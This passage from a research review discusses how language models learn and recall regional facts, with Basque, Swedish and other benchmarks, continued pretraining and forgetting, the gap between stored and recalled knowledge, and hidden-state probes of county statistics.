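Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would help much, because making a collection five times larger usually brings only small gains. They also found that the same facts tended to be common in all five of their collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so another general collection would mostly repeat those facts. But they counted only English text, and none of the collections focused on a particular region.

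The shape of the curve has held up better than the forecast, since Li's much newer models show the same logarithmic rise overall.

### Popular and unpopular subjects

Two other tests from the same period showed less benefit from larger models. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues built a question set called PopQA, using popularity on Wikipedia as a substitute for frequency in the training text. They concluded that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects and hardly at all on the least popular. Head-to-Tail, a 2023 test that sorts facts into popular, middling and obscure, found that larger models did not necessarily know more. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, saw clear gains from size on rare facts too, and noted that this differed from what Mallen and colleagues had found.

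The results are compatible if rarer facts need larger models, as Li's levels suggest. Most models of 2022 and 2023 would then have been large enough to improve on popular subjects but too small to improve much on obscure ones. "Unpopular" may also cover both a fact with 90 relevant documents and one with two, and a larger model may learn only the first.

### Basque text and more parameters

*BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison between adding text and adding parameters. Its test has 2,364 questions about the Basque Country and 2,392 about the wider world, all from the same Basque trivia sources. Each question has three options, so guessing scores 33.3%. One local question asks where the dance "Axuri Beltza" comes from (the town of Jaurrieta in Navarre), and one global question asks who wrote the music for the James Bond films (John Barry). Professional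 translators translated all the questions into English, so researchers can test the same fact in Basque and English.

In English, GPT-4 Turbo answered 72.2% of the local questions and 91.7% of the global ones correctly. On average, the models tested scored 27 points lower on local questions. Models that did better on one set tended to do better on the other, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two scores. Etxaniz and colleagues suggest that the balance of local and global material is similar across different developers' training texts.

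They then compared Meta's Llama 2 models with versions that had continued pretraining on Basque text, mostly news.

| Model | Local, in English | Global, in English | Local, in Basque | Global, in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.5% | 64.3% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 2 7B with Basque text | 47.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.6% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 13B with Basque text | 56.6% | 67.5% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
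| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% | 77.7% | 37.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with Basque text | 62.6% | 73.6% | 64.9% | 72.2% |

Increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters, without adding Basque training text, raised scores in English by 7.6 points on local questions and 13.3 points on global ones. Adding Basque text to the 13-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on local questions by 13.0 points, putting it 7.5 points, or about five standard errors, above the original 70-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model with Basque text scored 47.7% on local questions, slightly below the original 70-billion-parameter model's 49.2%.

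In Basque, both of the smaller adapted models easily beat the original 70-billion-parameter model. That comparison is less informative about knowledge, because the original model could barely handle the language. Its score on global questions fell from 77.7% in English to 54.2% in Basque, although both versions tested the same facts.

The adapted models learned their new facts from Basque text and could use most of them in English. The adapted 70-billion-parameter model scored only 2.2 points lower on local questions in English than in Basque.

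### Larger models gain more from the same text

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) repeated the comparison with the newer Llama 3.1 models. The models were trained on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text, repeated four times. The adapted models in the table were also trained on English instructions, which help preserve a model's ability to follow requests.

| Model | Local, in English | Global, in English | Local, in Basque | Global, in Basque |
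|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 77.5% | 45.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Basque text | 62.0% | 77.4% | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.0% | 85.5% | 53.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Basque text | 74.7% | 88.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |

The small adapted model again beat the large unadapted one on local questions, by 5 points in English and nearly 12 in Basque. The best small version, which was trained on the Basque text without the instructions, reached 66.3% in Basque. The large model led the small adapted one by 9 points on global questions in Basque, so weak Basque doesn't fully explain its low score on local questions.

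The large model trained on Basque text did best of the four. It scored 77.7% in Basque, higher than GPT-4o (74.8%) and slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (80.5%).

Training on the Basque text also increased the gain from model size. In English, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 6.5 points on local questions without the text and 12.7 points with it. For Llama 2, the gain from the smallest to the largest model similarly rose from 7.6 points before the extra training to 14.9 after it. This fits the exposure thresholds that Gu and colleagues measured, which fall as models grow. A fact that hardly appears is below the threshold for both sizes, but a few dozen more mentions may be enough for the large model but not the small one.

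When larger models score no better than smaller ones on a local test, the training text may contain too little about the place for size to matter. The larger models might clearly do better if all of them were trained on local newspapers. A shortage of local text could be one reason the Qwen3 models' scores plateau on LocalBench, but no one has tested this by training those models on newspapers from American counties.

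Adding regional text costs less than using a larger model. The extra training in the table took about 1,900 hours of processor time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 16,000 for the larger one, which will also cost more to run. But this method requires existing regional text. Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, contains about a thousandth as much Basque as English, and many places have much less written about them than the Basque Country.

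### What the models lost

Continued pretraining can erase facts as well as add them. In English, the smallest Llama 2 model lost 11.1 points on global questions (about 265 correct answers) and gained only 6.2 on local ones (about 146). The two larger models gained much more than they lost, dropping 2.9 and 4.1 points on global questions while gaining about 13 on local ones.

The average understates how widespread the largest model's losses were. The table shows how its English accuracy changed in each category after the Basque training.

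| Category | Local questions | Global questions |
|---|---|---|
| Basque and literature | +30.8 points | +9.7 points |
| Cinema and shows | +21.8 points | −9.7 points |
| Society and traditions | +13.5 points | −6.7 points |
| Science and technology | +11.7 points | −3.4 points |
| Music and dance | +9.7 points | −6.6 points |
| Culture and art | +9.5 points | −2.8 points |
| Sports and leisure | +6.5 points | −4.9 points |
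| Geography and history | +3.7 points | −8.3 points |

Global scores fell in every category except one, Basque and literature. Without that category, the average loss is about 6 points instead of 4. The local gains are also uneven. The category most like questions about counties is geography and history, which includes a question about which of three towns does not border Elorrio. The largest model gained only 3.7 points there, less than one standard error for 300 questions. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 10 points, so Basque text does contain such facts. The largest model may have gained less because it had already learned more of them.

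Models do not always lose global knowledge. The Llama 3.1 models kept their scores on global questions in English, and the larger one improved by 3 points. But after training on Basque text alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics in English fell from 87.2% to 68.4%. Adding English instructions to the training raised it to 81.2%. The two studies used different starting models and training procedures, so comparing them cannot explain why one model family lost trivia knowledge and the other did not.

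### Results from other regions

Continued pretraining had a smaller effect on knowledge about Sweden. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) has 1,293 open questions, mostly about guests on a popular radio programme and about sports events. For example, one question is what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan race (Husqvarna). AI Sweden's further training of Llama 3 8B on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text raised its score in Swedish from 19.9% to 23.1%.

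The scores of Google's Gemma 3 models rose with each increase in size, from 1.9% with 270 million parameters to 19.0% with 12 billion and 25.0% with 27 billion. At that rate, a model would need about one and a half to two times as many parameters to match the 3.2-point gain. In the Basque studies, extra text helped more than a fivefold increase in parameters. Llama 3 probably started with more knowledge of Swedish than Llama 2 had of Basque, which would leave less to gain.

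The adapted model made only a small net gain in Sweden, but many of its answers changed. It answered 134 questions that the original had missed, and it missed 92 of the 257 that the original had answered. Most of the new answers were about people little known abroad, such as television presenters. The lost answers included the starting point of the Gothenburg half marathon, a park called Slottskogen, which must appear often in Swedish text. Regional training can thus displace facts about the region itself. Kunz scored the answers by looking for the words of the reference answer in the model's reply, so some of the changes may only reflect the scoring method.

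A model trained on more regional text from the start can also do well for its size. EuroLLM 9B, built for European languages, scored 23.1% on the Swedish questions, close to the score of the Gemma model three times its size. The French model Luciole-8B also did well for its size on French regions. Chen and colleagues found that CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 13.1% on their French questions, against 3.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. But there were only 84 questions, so CroissantLLM got 11 right and Qwen3-1.7B got three, and the researchers treat the difference only as a sign of a trend.

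The evidence from four more languages is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered local questions better in the local language than in English, while general models on average did about as well or worse in the local language. After the researchers adjusted for language skill, the Greek and Polish models had a larger local-language advantage than general models, and the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. The researchers suggest that the training taught the Greek and Polish models new facts but mainly improved the Persian and Arabic models' language skill. They compared each adapted model with an average of other models, not with the model it was built from, so differences between the starting models may explain part of the result.

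### Language skill and local facts

Basque text teaches a model both the Basque language and facts about the Basque Country, so higher scores on questions in Basque could come from either. Asking the questions in English mostly separates the two, because better Basque should do little to help a model read an English question. The Llama 3.1 models' gains of 11 to 18 points on local questions in English are therefore mostly gains in knowledge.

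Another version of the small Llama 3.1 model supports this reading. Instead of the Basque text, it trained on about 500 million tokens of instructions that a model had translated from English into Basque. These instructions contained little about the region. Its score on a test of Basque grammar rose from 69.6% to 83.7%, but its score on local questions in Basque fell slightly, from 45.0% to 43.0%. The version trained on the Basque text scored 92.7% and 66.3% on the same tests. Because that version was also better at Basque, the comparison does not fully separate language skill from local knowledge, but it does show that better grammar alone did not improve answers to local questions.

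The local gains probably did not come from the adapted models having seen the test questions. The models could have seen the questions, because Etxaniz and colleagues had collected them from public web pages that have since disappeared, and the Basque training text came largely from the web. But training on those pages should also have made the global questions from the same sources easier, and in English those became harder for all three Llama 2 models. The drop in global scores also makes it unlikely that the local gains came simply from more training, though neither Basque study included a model trained further on the same amount of general English text.

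*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether regional text helps when the language stays the same, as it does across American counties. The study trained small models from scratch, each on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news from a single continent. Every model predicted unseen news from its own continent better than news from elsewhere. A model trained on the same amount of news from all four continents did better overall, but slightly worse than each local model on that local model's own continent. This suggests a trade-off between regional and global knowledge even within one language, at least when model size and the amount of text are fixed. The tests measured how well the models predict articles, not how well they answer questions about them.

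Mukherjee and colleagues also labelled each article with its web address, country and continent. They tested the models on pairs of questions with the same wording but different answers in two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. Without labels in training, a model with 1 billion parameters shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 6.0% of pairs, and one with 3 billion did so in 21.4%. With labels, the figures were 7.8% and 24.1%. Tripling the parameters helped far more than labelling the text on this task, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the larger size.

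## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that answers a question wrong may still have stored the fact and failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of a set of Wikipedia facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the set without reasoning first. Models probably get some questions about counties and towns wrong for the same reason. But local news and statistics are much rarer than Wikipedia facts, so models are more likely not to have stored them at all.

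### One fact, three tests

According to Wikipedia, three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Glasgow band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether models had encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues gave them the article's text up to the word "bassist" and had them continue it, which is very close to what a model does in training. A direct question asks which bassist formed Love and Money with the three former members of Friends Again. It keeps the article's order, band before bassist, but leaves out the rest of the passage. The reversed question names Paterson and asks for the band. If a model can continue the passage but cannot answer the questions, it has encoded the fact but does not recall it.

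The full test has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Two of the ten questions test encoding, one through the continuation task and the other through a direct question placed after the same passage. Four test recall, with two wordings each of the direct and the reversed question, and the last four are multiple-choice versions of those four recall questions. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Encoding is scored only from answers given without reasoning, so that a model cannot work out the answer.

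A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding question, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall questions, which widens the gap between the two. By this standard, GPT-5 recalled only 65% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed the direct questions, which follow the order of the original text, for 83% of them. Counting only the direct questions would therefore remove about half of its recall failures.

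### Recall in small and large models

Google's four Gemma 3 models are the only ones in the test with published sizes.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Share of encoded facts recalled without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 37% |
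| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 74% |

The last column shows that the larger Gemma models also got better at recalling the facts they store, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall it better. They point out that facts encoded but not recalled without reasoning grew to 40% of the whole set in the larger models. But if Gemma 3 27B had recalled the same share of its encoded facts as the 4B model, it would have got 18.5% of the set instead of 36.2%.

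Larger models are missing fewer facts, and recall failures make up more of their remaining errors. Without reasoning, recall failures accounted for about 36% of the facts that Gemma 3 4B did not know and 64% of those that Gemma 3 27B did not know. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern in instruction-tuned models. When larger models gave a wrong answer, they were more likely to have assigned an appreciable probability to the right one.

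### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was also larger than the encoding gap in nine other models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models. Small models thus often lack rare facts, while very large models are more likely to have stored them but fail to recall them.

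Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 passed the reversed questions for 74% of its encoded facts and the direct questions for 83%. The difference disappeared on the multiple-choice versions, where nine models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

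Multiple choice is weak evidence for that, because the options include the answer the model would otherwise have to recall. The options for the question about Paterson's band were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, and the question rules out Friends Again. A model that has learned the fact only in the article's order can check, for each remaining band, whether its bassist was Paterson.

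Other experiments suggest that models store the two directions of a fact separately, as Lu and colleagues found with companies and their representatives. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that make models better at reversed questions. These methods worked only if training also required the model to predict the name that the reversed question asks for, and the models' internal representations looked like two entries instead of one. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that showing models both orders in training largely removed the difference between directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reduced the weakness by changing the training recipe, which raised a 1-billion-parameter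 model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

If models store the two directions of a fact separately, some of what Calderon and colleagues count as recall failures are cases where the model never stored the direction the question needs. This matters for local questions because a page about a county usually names the county before describing it. A question that gives the description and asks for the county reverses that order, and to answer it a model may need training text that puts the description first.

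### Guessing from the passage

The encoding test gives a model a typical passage of about 100 words, which might help it guess the answer. For example, a description of a 1980s Glasgow band narrows down the possible bassists. If models often guessed correctly, the test would overstate how much they have encoded and count too many errors as recall failures.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this when they selected the facts. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which built the test, to reject answers that could be guessed from the passage or from common sense. In one example from the instructions, the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa, and anyone can name the country from the city without knowing the airline. Three further checks, including one for difficulty, left 36% of the 33,709 candidate answers.

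These checks rely on a model's judgement of what is easy to guess, and do not measure how often a model would continue a passage correctly if it had never seen the fact. Gemma 3 1B's low encoding score suggests that the passage does little to help a weak model guess, but a larger model knows more about the subject and can guess better. The strongest models still passed nearly all the encoding tests when the pass mark rose from half of the answers to 99%. This makes lucky guesses unlikely, though a model can make the same well-informed guess eight times. A more direct check would use passages about events that happened after the models' training text ends.

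### Hints and hidden states

Another way to look for stored facts is to give the model a hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. On three English trivia tests, this corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of 16 models, and a smaller share in the three weakest. The share of errors corrected did not fall as models grew to 72 billion parameters, although larger models made fewer errors without the hint.

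Giving a model the first token of an answer also makes guessing easier. Someone who knows only that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may well say Paris. To separate guessing from recall, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token on 60% to 67% of questions, against 50% expected by chance. If models do no better than chance on facts they have not stored, they recognised the correct token on only about 20% to 33% of these questions. The comparison excluded questions where the correct token was already among the model's likely candidates, and the share may be higher on those. Still, the first token probably corrects some errors by helping models guess.

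In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. On average, the classifier's score for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 40% higher than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, particularly where the model produced few different wrong answers. The classifier's advantage ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B, so models of similar size can differ greatly in how much of their stored knowledge appears in their answers.

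Later training can also make stored facts harder to recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model further on one subject cut its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so this does not prove that the lost answers were still stored. But a recall problem may also explain why the Swedish-trained model in Kunz's test could no longer name the starting point of the Gothenburg half marathon. It is a less likely explanation for why models lost global facts after training on Basque text, because those facts were tested with multiple-choice questions.

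### Reasoning before answering

Calderon and colleagues report that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but not recalled directly, and no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

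The Gemma 3 models have no such training, so they were prompted to reason step by step. With this prompting, Gemma 3 27B recovered only about a fifth of its unrecalled facts. The three larger Gemma models became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to answer correctly every time.

Reasoning can help a model answer a question like who formed a band, even though there are no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this in *Thinking to Recall*. One is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length, its accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

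The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when given the facts it had listed, with the answer removed, but not when given meaningless text of similar length.

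False facts in a model's reasoning make its final answer less likely to be right. On one of the tests, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. A model that knows little about a county has fewer true facts to draw on and may invent some, so reasoning could help less with questions about that county than it does with rare Wikipedia facts.

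Models do not automatically reason in the way that best helps recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling them to think step by step improves their accuracy on trivia, although they do not need this instruction for mathematics. It also reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall better.

Longer reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy either, according to tests of 14 models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025). With longer reasoning, several models began to answer questions they had previously declined, often wrongly. These results are compatible with the gains from reasoning, because the tests mainly compared shorter with longer reasoning, and the researchers note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

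They also prove a limit on what reasoning can do. A model's parameters do not change while it reasons, so reasoning cannot add information about an arbitrary fact. Suppose that a question has *m* equally likely answers and that the parameters hold *I* bits of information about which one is right. However long the model reasons, then,

P(wrong answer) ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*.

If there are 200 plausible founding years and the model has 2 bits of information about the right one, it will be wrong at least 61% of the time. This limit assumes that the model can't infer the answer from other facts. That is roughly true of founding years but not of household incomes, which a model can estimate from what it knows about a region.

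### County statistics in hidden states

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, most closely test whether models hold information about counties that does not appear in their answers. They prompted four models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to complete sentences stating 2019 statistics for 3,142 American counties. Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For other statistics, its answers clustered on a few values.

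The researchers then fitted a linear formula that estimates a statistic from the model's hidden states, and tested it on counties in states excluded from the fitting. For most statistics, the formula's estimates ranked the counties more accurately than the model's written answers did. The advantage was largest for less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For population and unemployment, the written answers were as good or better.

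The estimates from hidden states improved consistently as models got larger, while the written answers improved less consistently. A test that scores only written answers may therefore miss some of what a larger model has learned about counties.

But this hidden information consists of good estimates, not stored figures. The formula did not reproduce exact values, so many of its estimates would probably fall outside LocalBench's 2% tolerance. It was also fitted to true figures for other counties, which the model does not have when it answers a question. A version that used no true figures for the statistic in question still ranked counties better than the written answers did. Its correlation was about 0.07 higher on average, on a scale that runs up to 1.

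Reasoning did not consistently improve answers about these statistics. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built from it, which typically wrote 1,767 tokens per answer compared with Qwen2.5's eight. QwQ-32B did much better on the three county statistics that Qwen2.5 had found hardest, but not overall. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it estimated a figure using the national rate and the possible effects of Hurricane Sandy rather than recalling one.

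### From Wikipedia to local news

Models that encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested may still not have encoded local news or county tables. Developers probably prioritise Wikipedia in training, and Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening summaries of its articles, which usually leave out details such as a town's founding year. Even the rare facts in the test are about subjects with their own Wikipedia article, whereas a detail about a county programme may appear in a single news story. The selection rules also excluded figures that change over time, such as median household income, unless the passage gave a date.

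Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which are close in size to Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, had not encoded 36% and 24% of these well-documented facts. The share is probably much larger for county facts. The Qwen3 models apparently answered LocalBench without reasoning, so recall failures may still have lowered their scores. But recall failures are a doubtful explanation for the plateau, because the Gemma models' recall of Wikipedia facts without reasoning rose by nearly 13 points from 12B to 27B, while narrative accuracy on LocalBench was flat from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B.

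An encoding test built from local newspapers could show whether the models lack local facts or store them without recalling them. Researchers would give the models each article up to the answer and have them continue it. If Qwen3-235B-A22B completed many more of the articles than Qwen3-32B, it would have stored facts that it did not recall when answering the LocalBench questions. If neither model could complete them, the facts would most likely be missing from both.
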